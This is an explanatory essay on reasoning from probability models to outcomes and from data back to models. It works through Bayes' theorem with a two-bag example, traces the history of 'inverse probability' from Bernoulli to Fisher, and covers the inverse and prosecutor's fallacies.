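# Direct and inverse probability: reasoning from models to outcomes and from data to models

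## What is the difference between reasoning from a model and reasoning from data?

Probability theory supplies mathematical models of uncertain processes, such as the toss of a coin, the spread of influenza or the arrival of light from a star. We can assume that a model is correct and calculate how probable each possible result is, or we can start with a result and ask which of several models produced it. Older writers called these two kinds of reasoning direct and inverse probability. *All of Statistics* (Wasserman, 2004), a textbook for graduate students, divides the subject the same way, into probability theory, which describes the outcomes to expect from a given process, and statistical inference, which uses outcomes to learn about the process that generated them.

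Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening notes of an MIT statistics course, illustrate the difference with a coin. If the coin is fair and is tossed 100 times, the probability of 60 or more heads is about 0.028, and that is the only right answer. Suppose instead that the coin's origin is unknown, and we want to judge whether it is fair after 100 tosses have given 60 heads. Orloff and Bloom warn that statisticians might draw different conclusions from those same 60 heads without any of them making an arithmetic mistake.

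It is easier to see where disagreement can arise in a smaller example. Two bags of balls look the same from outside. In bag A, 70% of the balls are red and the rest are white. In bag B, 30% are red. Someone takes one bag, without revealing which, and draws five balls, putting each one back and shaking the bag before the next draw. Four of the five are red. Which bag was it?

### From the bag to the balls

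Forward, or direct, reasoning goes from an assumed model to the probabilities of outcomes. If the bag is A, each draw has a 0.7 chance of being red, whatever came before, because every ball goes back. The probability of four reds followed by one white is 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.072. The white ball can be in any of five positions, so the probability of four reds and one white in any order is five times that, or about 0.360. For bag B, the same calculation gives 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or about 0.028. Repeating this for every possible number of reds gives the full set of forward probabilities.

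| Reds in five draws | Probability from bag A | Probability from bag B | Sum across the bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00243 | 0.16807 | 0.17050 |
| 1 | 0.02835 | 0.36015 | 0.38850 |
| 2 | 0.13230 | 0.30870 | 0.44100 |
| 3 | 0.30870 | 0.13230 | 0.44100 |
| 4 | 0.36015 | 0.02835 | 0.38850 |
| 5 | 0.16807 | 0.00243 | 0.17050 |
| Sum down the column | 1 | 1 | |

Each bag's column adds to exactly one because five draws from that bag must produce one of these six results.

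The description of the bag and the draws is a *generative model*, an account of how data arise that gives a probability to every possible observation. KIPAC's *Notes*, teaching material from an astrophysics institute at Stanford University, describe a generative model as a formal recipe for producing data, complete enough for a computer to follow and generate mock data sets. The recipe has to include every step up to the recorded numbers. For the image of a star, it covers the star's light, the absorption and blurring in the atmosphere, the telescope's optics and the imperfect detector. For the bags, it covers drawing the balls and recording their colours. If the person keeping the record misread the colour of one ball in twenty, that would belong in the model too, and the chance of recording a red from bag A would fall from 0.70 to 0.68.

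A *parameter* is an unknown quantity that picks out one model from a family. Here it is the proportion of red balls, which is either 0.7 or 0.3. Most real problems have more than one parameter. In an example from the Computational Uncertainty Lab's *Forward problem*, a public health office wants to model the number of confirmed influenza cases in each of the 32 weeks of a season. Each weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events that occur at some average rate. Each week has its own rate, so it takes 32 parameter values to pick out one model. Given those values, generating a season of imaginary case counts is routine. The lab uses "model" for the whole family of distributions, but for the two bags it is simpler to treat A and B as two rival models.

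The forward calculation does not depend on what anyone actually drew, so an analyst can fill in the whole table before drawing from a bag, or even for a bag that does not exist.

### From the balls to the bag

Backward reasoning, or inverse reasoning, goes from observed data to conclusions about the model that produced them. After four red balls have been drawn, only one of the table's six rows describes what happened. The probability of drawing four red balls is 0.360 under bag A and 0.028 under bag B.

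When these same numbers are used to compare models, they are called likelihoods. The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. Efron (2012), in *A 250-Year Argument*, a lecture on the long quarrel between schools of statistics, points out that a likelihood keeps the data fixed and varies the parameter, which is the reverse of how probability classes teach the formula.

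Because of this change, likelihoods need not add to one. For four reds they add to 0.3885, a total with no particular meaning because it depends on how many candidates are considered. A third bag, half of whose balls are red, would have a likelihood of 0.156 and raise the total to 0.545, though the draws would be the same. KIPAC's *Notes* on Bayes' law warn students not to assume that likelihoods add to one, and mention a case that could mislead them. For a single Poisson count, the likelihood does total one across all possible rates, but this is a peculiarity of the Poisson formula.

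So the likelihoods cannot be the probabilities of the bags, but they can be used to compare them. Four reds in five are 12.7 times as probable from bag A as from bag B. That ratio is the same whether one counts reds or records the exact order of the colours, because counting reds multiplies both likelihoods by five, the number of possible orders.

Turning the comparison into a probability for bag A also requires the *prior*, which is the probability given to each model before seeing the data. If someone chose the bag by tossing a fair coin, the prior for A is 1/2. If they picked it at random from ten bags, one of type A and nine of type B, the prior is 1/10.

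The rule for combining the two ingredients follows from the definition of conditional probability in a couple of lines. Write D for the data, four reds in five. The vertical bar means "given", so P(D | A) is the probability of the data given bag A. Now consider the joint probability that the bag is A *and* the draws give D. There are two ways to break it up. One can take the probability of A and multiply by the probability of D given A, or take the probability of D and multiply by the probability of A given D. Both products equal the same joint probability:

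P(A) × P(D | A) = P(D) × P(A | D)

Dividing both sides by P(D) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(A | D) = P(A) × P(D | A) / P(D)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the model after the data are taken into account. The denominator P(D) is the overall probability of four reds when the bag is unknown. Since the bag must be A or B, it is the sum of two terms:

P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A) + P(B) × P(D | B)

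With a prior of 1/2 for bag A, the term for bag A is 0.5 × 0.360 = 0.180 and the term for bag B is 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.014, so bag A's share is 0.927. With a prior of 1/10, the terms are 0.0360 and 0.0255, and bag A's share is only 0.585. The bags, draws and likelihoods are the same in both cases, so whether the four red balls make bag A very probable or only slightly more probable than not depends on how the bag was chosen.

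Working with odds is often quicker. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. A prior of 1/10 means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 12.7 gives odds of 1.41 to 1, which is a probability of 0.585, as before. This form also keeps the contribution of the draws (a factor of 12.7) separate from the prior odds.

### Why the two probabilities differ

The probability of the data given bag A is 0.360, while the probability of bag A given the data is 0.585. The two phrases are easy to confuse, but the difference is easier to see in counts. If the whole procedure with the shelf of ten bags were repeated 10,000 times, the average results, rounded to whole numbers, would be:

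| | Four reds in five | Any other result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag A | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |
| Bag B | 255 | 8,745 | 9,000 |
| Total | 615 | 9,385 | 10,000 |

The forward probability comes from the top row, where 360 of the 1,000 repetitions with bag A gave four reds. The backward probability comes from the left-hand column, where 360 of the 615 repetitions that gave four reds used bag A. Both fractions have 360 on top but different totals underneath, and the column total depends on how common each bag was to begin with.

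Mortality statistics have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses figures for the United States in the year 2000, when about 2.4 million people died, 1.36 million of them aged 75 or over. So the probability that a person was 75 or over, given that the person died, was 0.57. But there were 16.6 million people of that age, and the probability that one of them died was 0.082. Nobody would confuse "most of those who died were old" with "most of the old died". (Readers who follow up the encyclopedia entry should know that it attaches the labels the other way round from the historical usage, with "direct" for the probability of a hypothesis given data and "inverse" for the probability of data given a hypothesis.)

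The two kinds of reasoning are easier to confuse when the material is less familiar. KIPAC gives the example of a medical test that returns a false positive for 1% of healthy people and misses only 0.01% of sick people. A sick patient is almost certain to test positive. But if one person in 100,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 0.1% chance of being sick, because false positives far outnumber true ones. If one person in 100 has it, the chance is about 50%. The test is equally accurate in both populations, so the chance that a patient who tests positive is sick also depends on how common the disease is.

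In the medical example, the overall probability of a positive result was only 1% in one population and 2% in the other, but a low overall probability is not in itself a reason to believe anything about the patient. The same is true of the bags. With a prior of 1/10, four reds in five draws had an overall probability of just 0.06, yet they favour bag A heavily because they would have been even less likely from bag B.

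Mixing up the directions can also produce absurd results, as KIPAC show with an astronomer who counts photons, the particles of light, from a very dim star. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so a common rule of thumb uses the square root of the observed count as the margin of error. Nine photons become 9 ± 3, and one photon becomes 1 ± 1. If no photons arrive, the rule gives 0 ± 0, which implies that the star certainly emits no light. The square-root formula is a forward statement about how much counts vary around a given mean, and using it backward treats the observed count as if it were the mean. Working through the likelihood avoids this mistake. A star with a mean of one photon per observation would still yield none 37% of the time, so a count of zero is consistent with many dim stars.

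### Predicting the next ball

Often we want to know what will come out of the bag next, not which bag it is. This third task, prediction, uses both directions. It relies on a *predictive distribution*, which averages the probabilities of outcomes over the models, weighted by how probable each model is. The result is a *prior predictive* distribution if the weights come from the prior and a *posterior predictive* distribution if they come from the posterior. In *Bayesian Updating*, Orloff and Bloom (2014) compute both with the law of total probability, the rule used for P(D) above. They multiply each model's forward probability by the probability of that model and add the results.

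In the earlier example of the shelf of ten bags, the probability that a ball will be red before any draws is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. After four reds in five draws, the weights change from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.585 and 0.415, so the probability that the next ball is red rises to 0.585 × 0.7 + 0.415 × 0.3 = 0.534.

The 53.4% figure is the probability that the next ball is red when we aren't sure which kind of bag it comes from. Neither kind contains 53.4% red balls, and treating the bag as if it did gives the wrong probability for two reds in a row. The correct probability is an average over the real bags, 0.585 × 0.49 + 0.415 × 0.09, or 0.324. A bag with 53.4% red balls would give 0.534 × 0.534, or 0.285. Two reds are more likely than that because a red on the next draw would be further evidence for bag A, making a second red more likely.

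The opposite shortcut is to predict from the more probable bag alone. That gives 0.70 for the next ball, well above 0.534, because it ignores the 41.5% chance that the bag is B. The size of the error depends on how much uncertainty remains about the bag. With a prior of 1/2, the posterior for A would have been 0.927 and the posterior predictive probability 0.671, so using 0.70 would have been a smaller error.

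### "Bayesian" and "probability-theoretic"

Probability theory can be used to calculate both how probable the data are if the bag is A and how probable bag A is given the data, but the second calculation needs a prior as an input. The second calculation carries Bayes' name, but calling it "Bayesian" and the first "probability-theoretic" is misleading, because Bayes' theorem is itself a theorem of probability theory. KIPAC remark that "theorem" may be too grand a word for a one-step consequence of the definition of conditional probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that it is a mathematical triviality.

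Sources differ on where the disagreement about Bayesian methods begins. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics (2019) place it at the point where someone applies the identity to inference, with a system's unknown parameters in place of bag A. *The Frequentist School of Statistics* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) places it a step later, which seems more exact. Statisticians of every school use Bayes' formula when they know the prior, and they disagree only when they don't know it. The MIT OpenCourseWare *Syllabus* for the same course follows this division, listing Bayesian inference with known priors under "pure applied probability".

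Efron gives an example of backward reasoning with a known prior. A physicist who knew from a sonogram that she was having twin boys asked him how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had told her that one-third of twin births are identical, so the prior odds were 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of identical. Multiplying the two gives even odds. A statistician of any school could have done this calculation, because the prior is a proportion of actual births. Efron thinks Bayes' rule would cause no controversy if such priors were always available, and that the dispute is over whether to use it without them.

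That dispute is connected to another about what "probability" means. Frequentists take a probability to be the long-run frequency of a result in a repeatable experiment. Bayesians in the philosophical sense also use it to measure a state of knowledge or a degree of belief. Orloff and Bloom illustrate the difference with a bent coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. Both camps agree that *if* the chance is some number θ, then the probability of heads is θ. For the frequentist, however, θ is a fixed fact about this one coin and has no long-run frequency of its own, so it has no prior distribution. The Bayesian may agree that θ is fixed and still use a distribution to express uncertainty about its value.

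The direction of reasoning is separate from the meaning of probability, and the bags can illustrate every combination of the two. When a bag is chosen blindly from the shelf of ten, the posterior of 0.585 is both a degree of belief and a frequency, the 360 out of 615 in the table of repetitions. Going forward, a Bayesian can read the 0.360 for four reds from bag A as a degree of belief about five draws that will happen only once. The meaning of probability matters more when there is no shelf, only a single bag that somebody has left on a table for unknown reasons. A prior of 1/10 can then only be a degree of belief, and so can the 0.585 that follows from it, although the arithmetic is the same. Frequentists can also draw conclusions about the bag from the four reds, using methods they judge by their performance over repeated data from a fixed model, but they do not express those conclusions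 as a probability that the bag is A.

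## Why was Bayesian inference called inverse probability?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians called Bayesian inference "inverse probability". The name comes from a problem in early eighteenth-century mathematics. Mathematicians could start from a known chance, such as the 0.7 chance of a red ball from bag A, and calculate what repeated trials would probably produce. They wanted to reverse this and work out an unknown chance from the results.

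### Bernoulli's theorem

Early work on probability dealt mostly with games. The usual method, as Diniz and Bellhouse (2022) describe it in *Mr. Bayes and the classics*, was to assume the probabilities of simple events and calculate those of more complicated ones. This works for dice, because we can infer the chance of each face from the die's symmetry. But no such symmetry gives us the chance that a person of forty will die within a year, so we have to estimate it from records of what has happened.

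The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli made a start on such questions in *Ars Conjectandi*, which came out in 1713, eight years after his death. He considered an event that has the same chance at every trial, with each trial independent of the others, and proved that the proportion of trials in which it happens will probably be close to that chance. With enough trials, the probability gets as near to one as we like. In modern notation, θ is the chance, n the number of trials, X̄ the observed proportion and ε any margin we choose:

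P(θ − ε < X̄ < θ + ε | θ) → 1 as n → ∞

For bag A, θ is 0.7. In 100 draws, the probability that between 65% and 75% of the balls are red is about 0.77, and in 1,000 draws it is above 0.999. Bernoulli wanted to know how many trials would make the result "morally certain", or probable enough to treat as certain. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (Shafer, 2026), Bernoulli thought that a probability of 0.99 or 0.999 might do, but suggested that magistrates should set the level.

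This is a forward result, since it takes θ as given. If we draw 1,000 balls from an unknown bag and count 700 reds, the result does not by itself justify a probability of 0.999 that the bag's true proportion is between 0.65 and 0.75. That inference is tempting because whenever the observed proportion is within 0.05 of the chance, the chance is also within 0.05 of the observed proportion.

The two bags show what is wrong with this. In five draws from bag A, the observed proportion is within 0.15 of the true one if three or four are red, which has probability 0.309 + 0.360 = 0.669. For bag B, it is within 0.15 if one or two are red, which also has probability 0.669. So before the draws, the observed proportion has a 0.669 probability of falling within 0.15 of the true one, whichever bag it is.

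Now suppose that four of the five balls are red, a proportion of 0.8. Only bag A's proportion is within 0.15 of that, so the probability that the observed proportion is close to the true one is the probability that the bag is A. As we saw, this is 0.927 if someone chose the bag by tossing a coin and 0.585 if it came from the shelf of ten. If all five balls had been red, the probability of being close would have been zero, because neither bag's proportion is within 0.15 of 1. The figure of 0.669 is an average over all the results the draws might have given, and it need not apply to the one they did give.

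It isn't clear whether Bernoulli thought he had solved the reverse problem. Diniz and Bellhouse report that the historian Lorraine Daston reads his letters to the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz as an attempt to solve it with his theorem, an attempt Leibniz found unsatisfactory. Other historians reply that Bernoulli never claimed to have proved such a result.

### The "inverse" and "converse" problem

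Abraham De Moivre, a French mathematician living in London, greatly improved Bernoulli's calculations. In a pamphlet of 1733 he found the approximation to the binomial distribution now called the normal curve, and he included an English version in the 1738 edition of his textbook, *The Doctrine of Chances*. According to an advertisement at the front, the book would show what "reasonable Conjectures" one could draw from experiments, but his calculations still started from a known chance.

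The next edition, published in 1756 after De Moivre's death, added an argument in the other direction. According to this argument, if the ratio of events in "numberless Observations" converges to some value, that value expresses the law by which the events happen. Diniz and Bellhouse think the book's editor, Patrick Murdoch, wrote this passage, perhaps to defend De Moivre's claim to have solved the problem first. Even if we accept the argument, we can't use it to draw conclusions from a finite number of observations, such as five or five hundred.

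The problem was called "the inverse Problem" by 1749, when the physician and philosopher David Hartley wrote in *Observations on Man* that "an ingenious Friend" had sent him a solution to it. The friend had worked out, for an event that had happened p times and failed q times, how far the underlying ratio of causes was likely to differ from the ratio of p to q.

Many historians think that the friend was Thomas Bayes, an English Nonconformist minister with an interest in mathematics. Diniz and Bellhouse found that he and Hartley both attended a meeting of the Royal Society on 25 March 1742, though that is weak evidence of a friendship. Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?*, doubts that the friend's solution was Bayesian and thinks it was more probably an attempt to invert Bernoulli's theorem. Either way, Edwards points out that "inverse" at this stage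 described the problem and did not imply a particular method of solving it.

Bayes died in 1761. Two years later his friend Richard Price sent the Royal Society *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (Bayes, 1763), with a covering letter. Price called the subject "the converse problem". We know how many times an event has happened and failed, and we want the probability that its chance lies between any two limits we choose. Price believed that nobody had solved this before. He noted that De Moivre's rules were exact only for an infinite number of trials, and that it was not obvious how many trials would be enough in practice.

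Price had high hopes for the solution. Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, found that the separately printed copies, for which Price would have paid, had a much bolder title, promising a way to calculate "the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction". Stigler infers that Price, and quite possibly Bayes too, wanted to answer David Hume's sceptical essay on miracles. Diniz and Bellhouse think it more likely that Bayes came to the problem by studying De Moivre. If Bayes was Hartley's ingenious friend, he had at most eight months to read Hume, solve the problem and tell Hartley.

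### Bayes's table

To get a probability for the unknown chance, Bayes needed a prior, and he obtained one from an imaginary experiment with a square table. The table is so level that a ball thrown onto it is equally likely to stop on any equal part of the surface. (Later writers turned this into a billiard table, but Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022), in *Computing Bayes*, note that Bayes does not mention one.)

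Someone throws a ball onto a table one unit wide and draws a line through the point where it stops, parallel to the left and right edges. The line is at some distance x from the left edge, between 0 and 1. The person then throws another ball n times and counts a success whenever it stops to the left of the line. We cannot see the table, and have to judge where the line is knowing only that there were s successes and n − s failures.

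The first ball supplies the prior. Because the table is level, the line is equally likely to be anywhere across it, so the probability that x lies between a and b is b − a. This is a *uniform* prior. Like the coin toss that chose between the two bags, it describes how the unknown quantity came about, so it is more than someone's opinion.

Once the line is in place, the chance of a success at each throw is x, again because the table is level. A forward calculation then gives the probability of s successes in n throws as C xˢ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ, where C is the number of possible orders of the successes and failures. For four successes in five throws, this is 5x⁴(1 − x), which gives the familiar 0.360 when x is 0.7.

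From here the method is the same as for the bags, except that x can take any value between 0 and 1, so we add up areas under a curve where before we added two terms. Bayes wrote about areas of figures. Todhunter, in *A History of the Mathematical Theory of Probability* (1865), restated the argument with integrals. The probability that the line lies between a and b *and* that there are s successes is:

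∫ₐᵇ C xˢ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ dx

The overall probability of s successes, wherever the line may be, is the same integral taken from 0 to 1. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the posterior, and C cancels:

P(a < x < b | s successes) = ∫ₐᵇ xˢ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ dx / ∫₀¹ xˢ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ dx

After four successes in five throws, the probability that x is greater than one half is 57/64, about 0.89. In a simpler example from Price, an event has happened once and never failed, and the odds are three to one that its chance is above one half.

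Bayes also needed to justify using the rule in cases where no first ball has set the chance. His argument starts from the overall probability of s successes, which is 1/(n + 1) for every value of s. In five throws, for instance, each of the six possible counts has a probability of 1/6. The probabilities are equal because the first ball and the n later ones all stop at random, so the first is equally likely to have any place in the left-to-right order. Its place determines the number of successes.

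In a note he called a scholium, Bayes then considered an event about which we know nothing before the trials. He argued that we have no reason to expect it to happen any one number of times rather than another. We are in exactly that position with the table, so the same rule should apply. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, stresses that this argument concerns the counts we might observe. Many later accounts wrongly say Bayes argued that all values of the unknown chance must be equally probable because we have no reason to prefer one.

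According to Price's letter, Bayes began by assuming that all values were equally probable. He later worried that not everyone would find this reasonable, and moved his reasons into the scholium to keep the mathematics free of dispute. His caution was sensible, because it is a substantial assumption that every count is equally likely. It fails for the two bags, where three reds are 2.6 times as probable as five with a prior of 1/2. Todhunter observed that with the table we know every position of the line is equally likely, or at least know what we are assuming, whereas people who applied the result elsewhere often had no adequate grounds for doing so.

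When the numbers of successes and failures were both large, Bayes could not calculate the areas exactly and could only find upper and lower bounds. This may be one reason he never published the essay.

### Laplace and the probability of causes

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same method independently. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls Laplace's memoir the first widely read presentation of the subject. The memoir's title refers to "the probability of causes". According to Laplace's principle, if several causes could have produced an event, the probability of each cause given the event is proportional to the probability of the event given that cause. This principle covers causes of any kind, whereas Bayes had dealt only with an unknown chance.

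For the bags, this gives the same 0.927 for bag A as a prior of 1/2, because the principle in this form treats the causes as equally probable beforehand. Laplace later covered causes with unequal prior probabilities in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (first published in 1814; English translation, Laplace, 1902), where he says to multiply by the prior probability of each cause. This rule is the general form of Bayes' theorem, which, as Fienberg notes, Bayes himself never stated.

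Laplace gives the example of an urn containing two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. Laplace calculates the probability that a third draw will also be white. The urn must hold either one white ball or two. The probability of two white draws is 1/4 with one white ball and 1 with two. If these two cases were equally likely beforehand, their posterior probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5. The probability of a third white draw is therefore 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

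That answer assumes that the two kinds of urn are equally probable. If someone had coloured each ball by tossing a coin, an urn with one ball of each colour would have been twice as probable as one with two white balls, and the answer would have been 5/6.

The same reasoning with a uniform prior leads to Laplace's best-known formula, the *rule of succession*. Suppose an event has happened s times in n trials and we want the probability that it will happen next time. If we knew its chance x, the answer would be x. Since we don't, we average x over the posterior:

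∫₀¹ xˢ⁺¹(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ dx / ∫₀¹ xˢ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ dx

Integrals of this type have a simple value. The lower one is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, where s! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s. The upper one has one more success and one more trial, so it equals (s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)!. Almost everything cancels when we divide, leaving:

P(success next time) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

We can check this by counting gaps on Bayes's table. After n throws, the n + 1 resting places, including that of the first ball, divide the width of the table into n + 2 gaps. The next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. The s successes to the left of the line create s + 1 gaps on that side, so the probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

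After four successes in five trials, the rule gives 5/7, or about 0.71, a little below the observed frequency of 0.8. This is a posterior predictive probability, like the 0.534 for the next ball from the unknown bag.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and the sun had risen on every one of them, so he put the odds that it would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. The rule is for someone who knows only the number of successes and failures. Laplace added in the next sentence that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons, but people have often quoted the calculation without that sentence.

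### Laplace's return to direct arguments

In the 1780s Laplace tried to use inverse probability to analyse measurement errors, but he struggled to calculate how the average of more than a few observations would be distributed. In 1810 he overcame this difficulty with what we now call the *central limit theorem*. Under mild conditions, the sum or average of many independent quantities approximately follows the normal curve, almost regardless of how the individual quantities are distributed.

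This forward result made the choice between forward and backward reasoning seem less important. Shafer explains that with many observations the normal curve becomes so narrow that it overwhelms any reasonable prior, and Bayes' rule then gives practically the same limits as a direct argument in Bernoulli's style. Laplace kept Bayes' rule, but when he applied his theorem he usually gave only the direct argument.

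Comparing a small sample with a large one shows the effect. In the direct argument, the observed proportion falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true chance with probability about 0.95, so we put a margin of that size around the observed proportion. In the inverse argument, we start from a prior and find the range that holds the middle 95% of the posterior. The last row of the table replaces the uniform prior with one proportional to the chance itself, which favours high values.

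| | 4 successes in 5 trials | 700 successes in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct 95% limits | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.672 to 0.728 |
| Inverse 95% limits, uniform prior | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.671 to 0.728 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Posterior mean, rising prior | 0.750 | 0.700 |

With five trials, the two methods disagree and the choice of prior visibly changes the result. (The direct limits run past 1 because the normal curve is a poor approximation for so few trials.) With 1,000 trials, it hardly matters which method or which of the two priors one uses.

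Direct and inverse arguments gave matching numbers, but people interpreted the agreement differently. In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot rejected Laplace's use of priors. He argued that Bernoulli's theorem requires no assumption about how the urn was chosen, so Bayes' rule gains objective value only when its results come to coincide with the theorem's. The English statisticians Francis Edgeworth and Karl Pearson instead saw a direct argument as a shortcut to the posterior for a roughly uniform prior. Shafer thinks the agreement let mathematicians communicate easily without settling which view was right. He quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that Laplace "almost invited his readers not to notice the difference."

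The two methods could agree and both be wrong. Laplace combined the available measurements of Jupiter's mass and said one could bet a million to one that the true value lay within the limits he gave. Five years after Laplace's death, the astronomer George Biddell Airy showed that it was well outside them. A large sample can make the choice of prior unimportant, but it cannot correct a bad model or observations that are all off in the same direction.

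### How the names changed

Laplace seems never to have used the phrase "inverse probability". The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan titled a chapter of his 1838 *Essay on Probabilities* "On inverse probabilities", and Edwards knows of no earlier use of the English phrase. De Morgan used "the inverse method" to mean reasoning from an event to the probabilities of its possible causes, and he credited Bayes with using it first. Shafer credits De Morgan with the term "direct probability" too, but adds that the mathematician Joseph Fourier had apparently used the equivalent French terms in his teaching. The heading "Méthode inverse des probabilités" also appears in a summary of lectures given in Paris around 1800.

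Some accounts date De Morgan's terms to 1837, perhaps because of his long encyclopedia article on probability. According to Zabell's *De Morgan and Laplace* (2012), the article first came out separately that year. De Morgan also published a short paper in 1837 accusing Laplace and Siméon-Denis Poisson of presenting a direct probability as an inverse one. They had calculated the probability, given the chance, that the count would be close to its expected value. They then treated this as the probability, given the count, that the chance was close to the observed proportion. De Morgan calculated the second probability from a uniform prior to show that the two were different, but then made the same mistake in the 1838 *Essay*.

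From De Morgan onwards, "inverse probability" generally meant the Bayesian method, although "inverse" alone kept its older sense for some time. Todhunter's 1865 history refers to the "inverse use" of Bernoulli's theorem but never uses the word "inverse" in the chapter on Bayes.

The English statistician Ronald Fisher, who learned inverse probability at school, used the phrase less consistently. In 1912, while still a student, he proposed estimating a parameter by choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. He called a graph of these probabilities an "inverse probability system", but insisted that the probabilities were only relative. One could use them to compare two values of the parameter, but not to find the probability that the parameter lay within some range. In the bag example, one could say that four reds are 12.7 times as probable from bag A as from bag B, but could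 not turn that ratio into a probability that the bag is A.

Other statisticians took Fisher to be using Bayes' theorem with a uniform prior. This was an easy mistake because, with a uniform prior, the posterior peaks at the parameter value that makes the data most probable. In 1921 he responded by giving the word *likelihood* a technical meaning distinct from probability. Yet in 1922 he wrote that he must "plead guilty" to having based his 1912 argument on inverse probability, which seems to contradict what he said in 1912 and 1921.

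Edwards suggests that Fisher was still using "inverse probability" in a looser sense, for comparing parameter values, and had never accepted a full posterior distribution. But Fienberg cites an unpublished 1916 manuscript in which Fisher did not distinguish likelihood from inverse probability with a uniform prior, although he later claimed to have understood the difference by then. Even in 1930, Fisher gave the title "Inverse Probability" to a paper introducing his *fiducial* argument, an attempt to obtain probabilities for parameters without a prior. He described this argument as "perfectly direct".

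The modern labels came later still. The earliest use of "frequentist" that Fienberg found in the main English-language statistics journals is in a 1936 article mainly about the meaning of probability. "Bayesian" first appeared in print in 1950, in Fisher's notes for a collection of his own papers, and he used it for an approach he opposed. Over the next decade, the approach's supporters adopted the word and began calling everyone else's methods "frequentist".

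Shafer prefers "Bernoullian" for those methods, as Edgeworth did in 1918, because "frequentist" also names a view about what probability means. A person can hold that view and still use a prior to reason from data to models. The mathematician Richard von Mises, the best-known defender of the frequency theory, always maintained that Bayes' formula was the correct method of statistical inference.

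## Why do people mistake one direction for the other?

Psychologists use the term *inverse fallacy* for judging how probable the data are given a hypothesis when the question is how probable the hypothesis is given the data. De Morgan found this mistake in Laplace and Poisson and then made it himself. Most of the research on it uses word problems about medical tests, where we can check the answer by arithmetic.

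### A positive test for a rare disease

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of healthy people test positive. They asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, if we know nothing about the person's symptoms.

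The question left out how often the test misses a sick person. If it never does, the average results for 100,000 people are:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,095 | 94,905 | 100,000 |

Only 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive are sick, or just under 2%. Calculating with odds gives the same answer. A positive result is 20 times as probable for a sick person as for a healthy one, so it raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 20:999.

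According to CardioExchange's *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (2011), only 11 of the 60 participants answered 2%, while 27 answered 95%. An answer of 95% would be about right if half of the people tested had the disease.

For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care nearly the same question, but specified that the test detects every case. The median answer was still 95%, so the omission of that detail from the earlier question does not explain the result.

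People can arrive at 95% in several ways. They may swap the two probabilities, reading "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of people who test positive are healthy". They may also ignore how rare the disease is and treat sick and healthy as equally probable before the test, which gives 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. The CardioExchange author suspects that many participants simply subtracted the false-positive rate from 100%.

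We can distinguish between these explanations by changing the numbers. In a well-known problem about breast cancer screening, 1% of the women have cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of women without it. The probability of cancer after a positive result is 7.8%. Ignoring the 1% would give 89%, and subtracting the false-positive rate from 100% would give 90%. Swapping the probabilities would give 80%, which is close to the most common answer.

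Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, found further evidence that people swap the two probabilities. They asked 45 people to estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true given some data, and the probability that it was false given the same data. These answers should add to one, but they may not if people instead give likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the data given each hypothesis. Villejoubert and Mandel could predict how far the answers departed from Bayes' theorem, and from a total of one, by assuming that people had made this swap. The competing hypotheses were equally common in these problems, so ignoring how common they were would not have caused the errors.

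### The prosecutor's fallacy

In a criminal trial, the same mistake is called the *prosecutor's fallacy*. It means treating the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence as the probability that a person who matches is innocent.

An English jury convicted Andrew Deen of rape in 1990, in a case that relied heavily on DNA. A forensic scientist put the chance that an unrelated man would match the sample at one in 3 million. The prosecutor then asked whether the likelihood that the sample came from any man other than Deen was therefore one in 3 million, and the scientist agreed. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1993 and ordered a new trial, partly because of this exchange.

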